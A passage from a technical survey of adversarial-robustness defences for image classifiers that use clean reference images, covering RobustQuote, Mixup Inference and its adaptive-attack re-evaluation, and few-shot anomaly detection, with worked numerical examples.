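More recent defences apply the idea to other kinds of data. *KNN-Defense* (Jamali, Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues, 2025) uses nearest-neighbour search to defend networks that recognise 3D point clouds, the sets of points that laser scanners record. An attacker can add or remove points as well as shift them.

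*APC* (2026) also defends point clouds, but without a reference set. It trains a small module on pairs of clean and attacked point clouds to compute a counter-perturbation for each input. Clean examples influence its predictions only through the module's weights, as in generative purification. This removes the need to store and search a database, but updating the defence with different clean shapes requires retraining the module.

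The database can also hold examples of attacks. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) detects adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns confined to one region of an image. It collects patches from three existing attack methods, pastes them onto natural images at random positions and scales, and stores their features. At prediction time, it compares regions of the input with the stored patches and treats a close match as evidence of an attack. Such a database can be much smaller than a sample of all natural images, but a new patch that resembles none of the stored ones may go undetected.

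### A reference set of one to eight images

In factory inspection, the reference set can be tiny compared with a billion photographs. A few-shot anomaly detector receives $k$ pictures of flawless products, often fewer than ten, and has to flag defects in new ones. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2026) defends such a detector using only those $k$ pictures.

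The detector divides each picture into 1,024 small squares, or patches, and computes the features of each one with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that stays fixed throughout. The patches of the $k$ reference pictures form a memory bank $\mathcal M$. Each patch $p$ of a new picture gets a score equal to its distance from the nearest patch in the bank:

$$d(p)=\min_{r\in\mathcal M}\big(1-\cos(p,r)\big)$$

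The score for the whole picture is the average of the largest 1% of these distances, which come from about ten patches. The method uses the distances to the references directly as its answer and has no separate classifier to correct.

The nearest patch can switch abruptly as an attacker changes the image, which makes the gradient unreliable. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network to predict the distances and ran 20 steps of PGD on it, at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The attack raises the scores of flawless products and lowers those of defective ones.

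AUROC is the probability that a random defective picture gets a higher anomaly score than a random flawless one, so 50% is chance. With four reference pictures, the undefended detector's AUROC on MVTec-AD, a dataset of 15 product categories, fell from 97.5% to 25.8% under attack, which means flawless products usually scored higher than defective ones.

The defence has two components:

- PatchShift scores eight versions of the picture, seven of them shifted at random by up to 7 pixels in each direction, and takes the median distance at each location. DINOv2 cuts the picture along a fixed grid of 14-pixel squares. The attacker tunes the perturbation to that grid, so a small shift disrupts it.
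- FeaturePurifier is a small network $h$ that corrects each patch's features before the search. It trains on attacked and noisy copies of the $k$ reference pictures.

The purifier's training loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|h(\tilde p_i)-p_i\|_2^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|h(p_i)-p_i\|_2^2$$

where $p_i$ is a clean patch's features and $\tilde p_i$ is a perturbed version. The first term teaches the purifier to undo perturbations, and the second penalises it for changing clean features. The references therefore do two jobs, since they fill the memory bank and train the correction. They are all pictures of flawless products, however, so the purifier learns to repair normal patches that an attack has made look abnormal. It never trains on the opposite case, a defect that an attack has disguised.

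The purifier contributed more than PatchShift to detecting defective products. With four references on MVTec-AD, the purifier alone scored 78.4% under attack and PatchShift alone scored 53.7%. Together they scored 76.2%, slightly below the purifier alone, but located the defects within the image much better. An attack that accounts for both components lowered the combined score to 67.1%.

More reference pictures helped on all three test collections. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the defended detector's AUROC on clean pictures and the second is its AUROC under the standard attack:

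| Reference pictures | MVTec-AD | VisA | MPDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% / 65.1% | 85.5% / 51.6% | 72.3% / 52.1% |
| 2 | 96.8% / 72.9% | 87.9% / 57.4% | 74.3% / 52.5% |
| 4 | 97.7% / 76.2% | 89.5% / 61.8% | 76.3% / 59.4% |
| 8 | 98.2% / 82.6% | 90.5% / 62.0% | 78.8% / 60.8% |

On MVTec-AD, using eight reference pictures instead of one added 1.8 points on clean pictures and 17.5 under attack, so one reference would have seemed nearly enough if only clean pictures had been tested. The gain was also larger under attack on the other two datasets, but by a smaller margin. On those two, the defended detector with a single reference was barely better than chance under attack, so the defence mostly undid the reversal without restoring a useful detector.

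Four references can sometimes work as well as a full training set. On MVTec-AD, the four-picture defence scored 76.2% under attack, while PatchGuard, an adversarially trained detector that uses all the available training pictures, scored 68.3%. PatchGuard did better on the other two collections, with 75.8% on VisA and 70.6% on MPDD.

Khan and Krawczyk repeated each experiment with three random seeds. With one reference picture on MVTec-AD, the average under attack across 15 categories varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but some categories varied much more. Pills averaged 42.5% under attack with a standard deviation of 23.8 points, compared with 96.8% and 0.9 points on clean images. Leather averaged 99.7% under attack with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. These results show how unreliable the whole procedure can be with one reference, but not how much of the variation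 comes from the choice of picture, because the attack's starting point, PatchShift's shifts and the purifier's training also involve chance.

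## How does a network rebuild its features from one random image per class?

The defence in *RobustQuote* rebuilds the features behind each prediction from one random clean image per class, without a search. It is designed for vision transformers.

### Patches, the class token and attention

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) described a network that cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 196 tokens. The network adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position in the image. It also puts an extra token, the class token, before the others. The class token starts out the same for every image and collects information from the patches, and the classifier uses only its final value.

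Tokens exchange information through attention. The network computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with every token's key and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{Att}(Q,K)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt D}\right)$$

where $D$ is the length of the vectors. The token then receives the average of all the values, with these weights.

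A transformer repeats this in a series of blocks. Each block adds the result of the attention step to the token's existing content, passes the token through a small two-layer network (an MLP), and adds that result too. These additions, known as skip connections, preserve a token's old content from block to block, including any perturbation in the class token.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that the class token barely changes in the first few layers and changes rapidly in later ones, while patch tokens do the opposite. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that some feature dimensions serve only one type of token, and that the two types share fewer dimensions in deeper layers. The natural replacement for a class token is therefore another image's class token.

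### Quotation replaces the class token

A RobustQuote block sits between two ordinary blocks. The network first runs the input and the references separately through all the earlier blocks. Let $x$ be the input's class token at that point, and let $R$ be the stack of the references' class tokens, one for each class. The quotation module computes

$$a=\mathrm{Att}\big(Q_q(x),\,K_q(R)\big),\qquad \tilde x=P_q\big(a\,V_q(R)\big)$$

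where $Q_q$, $K_q$, $V_q$ and $P_q$ are learned linear maps and $a$ contains one weight per class. The class token then leaves the block as $\tilde x+\mathrm{mlp}(\tilde x)$. There is no skip connection from $x$, so the pull strength for the class token is 1.

The attacked input can still affect the prediction in two ways. Its class token supplies the query and so determines the weights, as in Zhao and Cho's retrieval network. Its patch tokens also stay in the network and may still carry the perturbation. In the main version of the defence, the new class token attends to them in each of the five ordinary blocks that follow the RobustQuote block.

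An invented example with three classes shows what one quotation step does. The input is an attacked picture of a cat. For simplicity, each reference directly contributes its evidence for cat, dog and bird, in that order. The dog reference contributes (1, 4, 0) and the bird reference contributes (0, 0, 4). Their attention scores before the softmax are 1 and 0. Only the cat reference changes, and its three candidates contribute (4, 1, 0), (3.8, 1.2, 0) and (3, 1.5, 0).

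| Cat reference | Its attention score | Weights on cat, dog, bird | Output for cat, dog, bird | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical photograph | 2.0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 2.91, 1.64, 0.36 | cat |
| Another typical photograph | 1.8 | 0.62, 0.28, 0.10 | 2.63, 1.86, 0.41 | cat |
| Cat curled up in shadow | 0.5 | 0.31, 0.51, 0.19 | 1.43, 2.49, 0.75 | dog |

Swapping one typical cat for another hardly matters, but the unusual cat changes the prediction, even though its evidence is still stronger for cat (3) than for dog (1.5). The main cause is the softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1. When the cat reference's score drops, the dog reference's weight rises from 24% to 51%, although the dog picture hasn't changed. If the unusual cat had scored 2.0, the output would have been 2.24 for cat and 1.98 for dog, and the prediction would still have been right.

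### Rectification corrects the patches

The second half of the block adds a correction $G$ to the input's patch tokens, $\tilde X=X+G$, so the input keeps its own features and the references only adjust them. Lemarchant and colleagues tried three versions. The simplest applies ordinary attention among the input's own patches, without using the references.

In the second version, reference-aware self-attention, the references determine which of the input's patches need correcting and which can supply the correction. For the reference of each class $\omega$, the module computes two tables of weights. The entries of $S_\omega$ are large where an input patch resembles a reference patch, and those of $T_\omega$ are large where it differs from one. Both tables have negative entries set to zero. The correction is

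$$G=P\Big(\sum_{\omega}a_\omega\,T_\omega S_\omega\,V(X)\Big)$$

where $P$ and $V$ are again learned linear maps. Multiplying the two tables sends content from input patches that look natural to input patches that don't. The third version, reconstruction, takes the content of the correction from the reference patches themselves.

Both reference-based versions reuse the quotation module's class weights, $a_\omega$. If an attack shifts those weights towards the dog reference, the correction to the patches will also come mainly from comparing them with that reference.

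### A fresh draw every time, in training too

The defender sets aside some of the training images as the reference set and sorts them by label. For each prediction, the system draws one image at random from each class, and all the inputs in a batch share the same draw to save computation. Only the references need labels. In their reply to the reviewers of *RobustQuote*, Lemarchant and colleagues note that setting the batch size to 1 gives each input a separate draw.

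The network also sees fresh draws throughout training, so it cannot adapt to particular reference images. The main part of the loss comes from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that rewards correct answers on clean images and agreement between the clean and attacked predictions:

$$L_{\mathrm{cls}}=L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(F(x,R),y\big)+\beta\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(x+\delta,R),\,F(x,R)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the whole image, $R$ is the reference draw, and $F$ is the network's output. $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two predictions differ, and $\beta$ is 2.

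Another term, $L_{\mathrm{rect}}$, is meant to stop the rectification module from altering clean images. For each patch $p$, let $g_p$ be the correction on the clean image and $g'_p$ the correction on its attacked version. The term is zero when

$$\|g_p\|_2\le\tau\,\|g'_p\|_2$$

and positive otherwise. With $\tau=0.5$, a clean patch can have a correction up to half as long as its attacked counterpart's before the loss penalises it. The total loss is $(1-\gamma)L_{\mathrm{cls}}+\gamma L_{\mathrm{rect}}$, with $\gamma=0.1$.

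### Accuracy when the attacker doesn't know the draw

Lemarchant and colleagues added one RobustQuote block after the seventh of the twelve blocks in DeiT3-T, a small vision transformer with 5.4 million parameters. Starting from weights trained on ImageNet, they trained the model for 40 more epochs (passes through the data) with TRADES. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They retrained the competing defences from the same starting weights.

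In the main tests, the attacker knows the network, its weights and the reference set, but not which images the system will draw. The attacker therefore computes the attack with one random draw, and the system makes its prediction with another. PGD-20 and PGD-100 are PGD attacks with 20 and 100 steps. "C&W-20" in this study is also a 20-step PGD attack, but with Carlini and Wagner's loss function, so it uses the whole perturbation budget instead of looking for the smallest change that fools the network.

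The strongest competitor was ARD+PRM, from *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022). It modifies adversarial training by randomly masking the gradients from some attention blocks and the perturbations on some patches.

| | CIFAR-10: DeiT3-T | CIFAR-10: ARD+PRM | CIFAR-10: RobustQuote | ImageNette: DeiT3-T | ImageNette: ARD+PRM | ImageNette: RobustQuote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
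| Clean | 79.41% | 80.57% | 78.54% | 82.42% | 85.32% | 82.73% |
| PGD-20 | 49.41% | 50.52% | 59.34% | 56.25% | 56.51% | 62.55% |
| PGD-100 | 49.38% | 50.46% | 60.10% | 56.08% | 56.28% | 61.89% |
| C&W-20 | 46.19% | 47.62% | 59.87% | 55.75% | 56.69% | 61.71% |

On clean images, RobustQuote is 0.9 points less accurate than the same network without references on CIFAR-10, and 0.3 points more accurate on ImageNette. ARD+PRM beats RobustQuote on clean images by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNette, but RobustQuote does better under attack. The paper gives its average lead over ARD+PRM under attack as 7.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on ImageNette. Those averages include AutoAttack, under which the lead is about half a point or less on both datasets. Without AutoAttack, the average lead across the three attacks in the table is 10.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.6 on ImageNette.

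Taking more steps hardly helps the attacker. On CIFAR-10, RobustQuote's accuracy is slightly higher under 100 steps of PGD than under 20. Lemarchant and colleagues suggest that extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to the references used in the attack, so it transfers less well to new ones. This is plausible, but the same pattern can also occur when the attack fails to optimise properly.

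A larger perturbation budget helps the attacker. Under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, the defence's accuracy falls from 70.60% at 4/255 to 34.95% at 16/255 and 10.07% at 32/255, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Using randomly drawn reference images that the attacker doesn't know therefore offers no protection once the perturbation is large enough.

### Which parts of the block help?

The quotation module provides almost all of the gain. The table gives the average over the four attacks on CIFAR-10 with different versions of the rectification module:

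| Rectification | Clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.88% | 56.43% |
| Random weights in place of attention | 78.88% | 56.49% |
| Input patches only | 78.11% | 56.34% |
| Reference-aware self-attention | 78.71% | 56.56% |
| Reconstruction from reference patches | 78.54% | 56.64% |

The best version is only 0.2 points better than no rectification, and it loses 0.3 points on clean images. An accuracy near 59% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.5 points from the sampling of those images. Comparing versions on the same images is more precise, but the paper reports one figure for each version and no repeat runs. These differences are too small to show that rectification works.

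The loss settings also matter little, except when the rectification term dominates. Raising $\tau$ from 0.1 to 1 changes accuracy under each attack by less than 0.8 points. Setting $\gamma$ to 0, which removes the rectification loss, lowers the robust average by 0.2 points. Setting it to 0.9 is far worse, reducing clean accuracy to 70.25% and PGD-20 accuracy to 51.68%.

The paper is also inconsistent about which version it tested. According to the text, the main results come from reference-aware self-attention, which is slightly better than reconstruction. But the main CIFAR-10 figures are identical to those for reconstruction, which has the higher average. This hardly affects the conclusions about accuracy because the two versions perform so similarly, but anyone reproducing the defence would need to know which one to build.

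The position of the block makes a much bigger difference:

| Position | Clean accuracy | C&W-20 | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After block 4 | 72.35% | 49.49% | 48.32% |
| After block 7 | 78.54% | 59.87% | 56.64% |
| After block 10 | 78.89% | 57.11% | 54.76% |
| After block 12 | 74.71% | 63.93% | 56.08% |

The result after block 4 agrees with the finding that the class token changes little in early layers. At that depth, the references' class tokens contain little information about what the images show, so the weights can't reliably pick out the right class, and the mixture would help little even if they could. The average after block 4 is slightly below that of ARD+PRM, so a badly placed block removes the whole advantage.

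After block 12, the class token goes straight to the classifier without taking any more information from the input's patches. The input then affects the prediction only through the attention weights, so this version is the closest to full replacement. It has the highest accuracy under C&W-20, but compared with the block 7 version, its accuracy is 3.8 points lower on clean images and 6 points lower under AutoAttack, which gets several draws per image.

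Using two blocks instead of one didn't help. The two combinations tested averaged 47.4% and 53.1% accuracy under attack, each lower than a single block at either of its two positions. Lemarchant and colleagues suspect that the two blocks compete with each other.

### Do different references really change the result?

Lemarchant and colleagues claim that a different set of references will have "drastically different results". They rely on this for the defence's security, because a perturbation made for one set should then fail on another. On clean images, though, a useful classifier needs to give similar results whichever references are drawn, since otherwise luck would decide whether it classified a photograph correctly.

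The paper doesn't test either half directly. It reports every accuracy as a single figure, for both clean and attacked inputs, with no spread across random draws of the reference images.

The average accuracies don't show how much a correct prediction depends on which reference images are drawn. Suppose each clean image $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of a correct prediction over random draws. The paper's clean accuracy of 78.54% on CIFAR-10 estimates the average $p_i$. At one extreme, every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, and the draw never changes whether a prediction is correct. At the other, every $p_i$ is 0.7854, and two independent draws disagree about whether the prediction is correct on $2\times0.7854\times0.2146$, or about 34%, of the images. For images attacked with PGD-20, this disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 48%.

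There is some indirect evidence for attacked images. When the attacker used the same references as the defender, accuracy under the PGD and C&W attacks fell by 3.8 to 12.8 points. So the random choice of references changes the outcome for a noticeable minority of attacked images, but "drastically" seems too strong.

The effect is probably smaller on clean images. Training penalises a wrong answer under every draw, which pushes the network towards the same correct answer whatever the references are. Clean accuracy also stays close to that of the network without references. Neither point rules out bad draws like those Agarwal and colleagues found in few-shot learning. RobustQuote should be less fragile because it also uses the input's own patches, but nobody has reported its accuracy under the worst draw.

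This matters more in practice because all the images in a batch share the same references. One unlucky draw affects the whole batch, so errors could come in bursts. Accuracy on the full test set hides this effect because it averages over many batches. With batches of 64 images (the size used to measure running time), a CIFAR-10 test would involve 157 draws. The choice of test images alone would make accuracy vary by about 5 points between batches, so only a larger spread would point to the references.

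The paper also argues that there are too many possible draws for an attacker to try one by one. CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, which allows roughly $10^{37}$ draws. But an attacker doesn't need the exact draw if a similar one works nearly as well. If the network has learned to give all cats similar class tokens, swapping one cat for another changes the mixture only slightly, as in the first two rows of the worked example, and most draws would produce nearly the same features. Class tokens that vary little within a class therefore make clean predictions stable but also make the references easier to imitate.

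### The cost of one image per class

Adding the block increased the time per batch from 66 to 170 milliseconds (about 2.6 times as long) and memory use from 29.3 to 64.7 megabytes (2.2 times as much), measured with ten classes and a batch of 64 CIFAR-10 images on an Nvidia V100 graphics card. It also increases the number of weights by 11%.

The computation grows with the number of classes. With ten classes, the network processes 74 images to classify 64. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would process 1,064. If each image had its own random draw of references, the network would need 1,000 reference images for every image it classified.

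Rectification grows even more steeply, because it compares every patch of the input with every patch of every reference. With 196 patches per image, that is about 38,000 pairs for one class and 38 million for 1,000 classes. Quotation needs only one comparison per class. In the published reviews of *RobustQuote*, both reviewers raised scaling as a problem. The reply attributes the 7.7-point gain on CIFAR-10 to the overhead, but the largest part of that overhead, the rectification module, adds only about 0.2 points in the ablation.

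This suggests a version that needs less computation, which the paper doesn't test. The references pass through the first seven blocks on their own, so their class tokens don't depend on the input. A defender could compute the class tokens of the whole reference set once and store them, much as Dubey and colleagues stored the class probabilities of their database. With quotation alone, each prediction would need 1,000 stored vectors instead of 1,000 images.

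Even so, the quotation step might work less well with 1,000 classes for a different reason, which is that more references share the attention weight. Suppose the reference of the right class has an attention score 2 higher than each of the others. It gets 79% of the weight with three classes, 45% with ten, and less than 1% with 1,000. To keep 79% with 1,000 classes, the gap would have to be about 8.2. Training may be able to produce such a gap between a cat and a lorry, but one random picture per class seems less likely to be enough for the many dog breeds in ImageNet.

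Lemarchant and colleagues propose replacing the per-class images with a fixed number of references that don't depend on the classes. The network would use these references only as examples of unperturbed images. The researchers told the reviewers they had no finished experiments on this idea, and no follow-up study seems to have tested it.

The proposal would suit rectification better than quotation. A clean picture of anything might help to show which patches look unnatural. But the quoted class token gets its content from the references, and a mixture of unrelated pictures would carry little information about whether the input is a cat. The network would need another way to rebuild the class token, and in the present design quotation accounts for the gain.

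*Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes a related defence that needs no reference images, so its compute doesn't depend on having one per class. The defender trains a few extra tokens, keeps them secret and adds them to the input's tokens at every prediction. This brought the features of attacked ImageNet images much closer to their original values when the attack didn't account for the extra tokens. However, the tokens are the same for every input, so the defender has to protect a fixed secret instead of drawing new reference images each time.

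## What happens when an input is blended with random clean images?

RobustQuote needs a network that someone has built and trained to use its references. Mixup Inference, the blending defence of Pang and colleagues, changes only the pixels, so it can run on an existing classifier. Its prediction is the average over several blends, each with a different clean image:

$$\tilde x_k=(1-\lambda)\,x+\lambda\,s_k,\qquad \hat z(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} z(\tilde x_k)$$

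Here $x$ is the input, $s_k$ is the $k$-th clean image, $\lambda$ is the pull strength, $z$ gives the classifier's scores for each class, and $K$ is the number of blends.

### What blending does to the perturbation

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in the clean photograph, the attacker raises it to 108, and the same pixel in the reference is 200. At a pull strength of 0.5, the blended pixel is 154, compared with 150 without the attack. Blending reduces the attacker's change from 8 to 4, but it also shifts the clean value by 50.

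Blending shrinks the photograph's content by the same factor as the perturbation, so their relative size doesn't change. In an equal blend, if two neighbouring pixels differed by 20 in the photograph, its contribution to their difference falls to 10. With a linear classifier and references that favour no class, a margin of −1 on the attacked image would become −0.5, so the prediction would still be wrong.

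For the defence to work, the network's response to the content of the photograph should therefore shrink roughly in proportion to the photograph's weight in the blend, so that the right class stays ahead. Its response to the perturbation should shrink more, which is plausible if the attacker tuned the perturbation to the unblended image.

### References from the predicted class or from the others

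Pang and colleagues propose two rules for choosing the clean images, both based on the undefended classifier's prediction for the input. The predicted-class rule draws random images from the predicted class, and the other-class rule draws them from all the remaining classes.

The table compares the rules in the idealised linear case from earlier, where a clean image has a confidence of 1 in its true class. It gives the average confidences for ten classes and a pull strength of 0.5, excluding any remaining effect of the perturbation. "Attacker's class" means the wrong class that the undefended classifier predicts for the attacked image.

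| Input | References | True class | Attacker's class | Each remaining class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Predicted class | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | Other classes | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Attacked | Predicted class | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attacked | Other classes | 0.556 | 0 | 0.056 |

The predicted-class rule is ideal for clean images that the classifier gets right, since the references also belong to the correct class. For an attacked image, the attacker has chosen the predicted class, so every reference belongs to the wrong class. The true class and the attacker's class then tie at 0.5, and any remaining effect of the perturbation tips the result towards the attacker's class. The same happens to clean images that the classifier gets wrong, with the wrongly predicted class in place of the attacker's.

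The other-class rule weakens predictions on clean images, but it leaves the true class 0.556 ahead of the attacker's class. If the perturbation can still shift the difference between them by 0.3 in the attacker's favour, the true class leads by about 0.26 under this rule and trails by 0.3 under the predicted-class rule. If the remaining shift is 0.7, both rules give the wrong prediction.

The references contribute only 0.056 of the true class's confidence, because only one in nine of them shows the right class. With CIFAR-100's 100 classes, they would contribute about 0.005. The references in the other-class rule therefore provide almost no information about what the image shows. They help by changing the image around the perturbation without adding support for the attacker's class.

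An attacker who knows the other-class rule can also exploit it with a perturbation that leaves the undefended prediction correct and causes an error only after blending. The defence then excludes the true class from the references. The attacker's advantage is small here, the same 0.056, but it arises because the defence chooses references using a prediction that the attacker can influence.

Pang and colleagues use the predicted-class rule to detect attacks and give no accuracy for it on its own. In the idealised case, when the defence blends an input with images of its predicted class, confidence in that class stays at 1 for a clean image but falls towards 0.5 for an attacked one. A combined version of the defence applies this check first and uses the other-class rule on inputs that look suspicious. Pang and colleagues' released code sets the detection threshold at 0.2, with a pull strength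 of 0.5 for the check and 0.6 for the correction. A perturbation strong enough to survive blending also keeps the confidence high, so the attacked image may pass as clean.

### The original results

Pang and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50 networks, against PGD attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They averaged 30 blends for each prediction. They trained some networks with ordinary mixup and others with interpolated adversarial training, which combines mixup with adversarial training and uses equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The pull strength for the other-class rule was 0.5 for the networks trained with ordinary mixup and 0.4 for the others.

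In the main tests, the attacker did not know about the blending. Blending raised the mixup-trained network's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 3.6% to 26.1%. It raised the accuracy of the stronger network, which was trained with interpolated adversarial training, from 42.5% to 63.4%. A gain of about 21 points on a network that already resists attack would be a large improvement for a defence that needs no further training.

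Pang and colleagues also tried an attack that accounted for the blending, with between 1 and 30 samples. The stronger network's accuracy was still roughly 57%, so most of the gain seemed to remain.

### The re-evaluation

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry re-tested the defence and twelve others from leading machine-learning conferences. They were suspicious because attacks designed for the defence had done little better than attacks that ignored it. A tailored attack should normally do much better, and if it doesn't, the attack may be at fault.

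The original paper also gave conflicting descriptions of that attack. In one part, the attack averaged the finished perturbations from several separate PGD runs. In the appendix, it was a single run that averaged the gradient over several blends at every step. The code used the first method. If each of those runs fails, their average is unlikely to succeed, and averaging can also leave much of the allowed perturbation unused. Suppose 18 of 30 runs raise a pixel by 8 intensity levels and the other 12 lower it by 8. The average raises it by only 1.6 levels, a fifth of the allowed change.

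Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in their attack. They ran 50 steps of PGD, each of size 1/255, and computed the gradient through the whole defence, using as many blends as the defence did. This gradient is straightforward to compute because a blend is a weighted sum of pixels. They drew new clean images at random at every step, and again when they tested the finished perturbation.

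| Attack on the network with interpolated adversarial training | Robust accuracy with the other-class rule | Gain over the undefended 42.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, attacker unaware of blending | 63.4% | 20.9 points |
| Original test, attacker aware of blending | roughly 57% | about 14.5 points |
| Re-evaluation, blending inside the attack | 43.9% | 1.4 points |

The remaining 1.4 points are not good evidence of a benefit, because the standard error from sampling the test images would be about 1.6 points with 1,000 images, the number the released code uses for its comparison methods. Tramèr and colleagues also think that more steps or repetitions would probably lower the 43.9% further, but they didn't try because each step requires many passes through the network. The defence also needs many passes to classify each image. Pang and colleagues list 30 blends per prediction, while the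 re-evaluation describes 15 for the other-class rule.

The attacker in this test had the pool of clean images but could not know which ones the defence would draw. On CIFAR-10, that uncertainty gave the defence almost no extra protection. This fits the idealised case, where references from other classes serve mainly as a varied background and one random set is much like another.

The two rules for choosing references by class fail for different reasons. The predicted-class rule relies on the prediction that the attack has corrupted, and the idealised case shows this problem even when the attacker knows nothing about the defence. The other-class rule avoids adding support for that prediction, but it helps little once the attacker designs the perturbation to survive blending.

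At the suggestion of Pang and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues attacked only the other-class rule, so the predicted-class check, the combined version and the CIFAR-100 results have not had the same test. The re-evaluation also covers only blending pixels with images that have no particular connection to the input. A defence that retrieves similar images, or replaces features deep in the network, uses references that carry information about the input's class, and it needs to be tested with an attack designed for it. Tramèr and colleagues stress that the techniques behind the thirteen defences may still have merit, but that the original tests could not establish it.

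### Why random changes lose their effect

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), give a more general reason to expect little from defences that change the input at random. To be useful, the system must give the same prediction for a clean image whatever random change it applies. But if the network ignores the random changes, an attack on it works much as it would without them.

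They work this out for a one-dimensional problem with two classes, whose values follow normal distributions centred on −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1. If that number also has a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can shift each value by 1, their formulas give:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct under attack, as a share of all inputs | Correct under attack, as a share of inputs correct before it |
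|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 50% | 59% |
| Random change, classifier not adjusted | 71% | 50% | 70% |
| Random change, classifier adjusted to it | 76% | 50% | 66% |
| Adjusted, with a majority vote over very many draws | 84% | 50% | 59% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as in the last column. By that measure the defence helps at first, then loses its whole advantage as the classifier regains its clean accuracy. By the measure in the middle column it never helps at this budget. The apparent gain comes entirely from the clean predictions that the random change spoiled. (With a budget of 1.5 the unadjusted defence does raise the middle figure, from 31% to 39%, and with a budget of 0.5 it lowers it from 69% to 61%.)

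They did not test Mixup Inference, and blending differs from this toy problem because the references have content of their own, but the parallel is close. Mixup training teaches the network to keep track of the input's class in a blend, and averaging 30 blends removes most of the remaining randomness. Both steps protect clean accuracy and probably make attacks easier. The mixup-trained network gained more from blending than the ordinarily trained one, which seems to contradict this, but the attacker in that test was unaware of the defence.

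### Blending since the re-evaluation

*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), which proposes a different kind of training, still uses the accuracy that Pang and colleagues first reported for Mixup Inference, although that figure had not held up. It compares the figure with its own method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 10-step PGD, and notes that Pang and colleagues had not used AutoAttack. The new method scores higher, so the comparison isn't unfair to Mixup Inference.

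Recent work has mostly moved away from blending the input with other images. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, average the features of slightly shifted copies of the input and use no clean references. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) describes a defence for CLIP that adjusts the strength of its correction for each input, whereas Mixup Inference uses the same strength for every input.

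*ReACT-CLIP* also identifies a flaw in how researchers test corrections. It gives an example in which the undefended classifier is right on 66.5% of clean images, yet the reported accuracy after attack and correction is 73.5% at a budget of 1/255 and 85.3% at 16/255. The standard attack moves each image away from its true label, even if the classifier already got it wrong. A correction that reverses this movement can then push a misclassified image into the right class, so the attack has in effect leaked the true label. *ReACT-CLIP* recommends counting only images that the classifier got right beforehand. That removes the leak but, as the toy problem shows, it can also make a defence that damages clean accuracy look better than it is, so a test needs to report clean accuracy as well.

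No blending defence from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the pool of clean images and measured the effect. The nearest evidence comes from *On the Use of Anchoring for Training Vision Models* (2024), which is about generalisation, not attacks. Anchoring gives a network a reference image and the difference between that reference and the input. The study found that standard training made poor use of a more diverse reference set, because the network saw too few of the possible combinations of reference and input and risked learning shortcuts.

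The number of possible image pairs grows much faster than the training set, so training covers only a small fraction of them. If each of 50,000 training images can serve as the reference for any other, there are about 2.5 billion pairs, and 200 passes through the data with one random reference per image cover at most 0.4% of them. The study's remedy was to sometimes hide the reference from the network during training. It is unknown whether a more varied pool would make blending safer, and the re-evaluation gives little reason to expect it, since the attack worked by averaging over the pool.

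## Can class averages, dataset statistics or altered copies of the input serve as the reference?

Mixup Inference must store a pool of clean images. A summary of clean data, such as one vector per class or the mean and variance of a whole dataset's features, takes up far less space. A defence can also compare the attacked image with altered copies of itself, which requires no clean data. Most of the recent work on these options protects CLIP, which people often use without training it for their own task.

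### Class names as prototypes

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Its developers trained them on 400 million images with captions, so that an image and a text that belong together get similar features. CLIP can then sort images into classes for which it has no labelled examples (zero-shot classification). The user puts each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns the sentence into a vector $t_c$. CLIP compares the image's features $z$ with all these vectors:

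$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(z,t_c)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z,t_j)/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is usually 0.01, so small differences in similarity produce large differences in probability. With only two classes, a similarity of 0.28 to cat and 0.25 to dog gives cat a probability of 95%.

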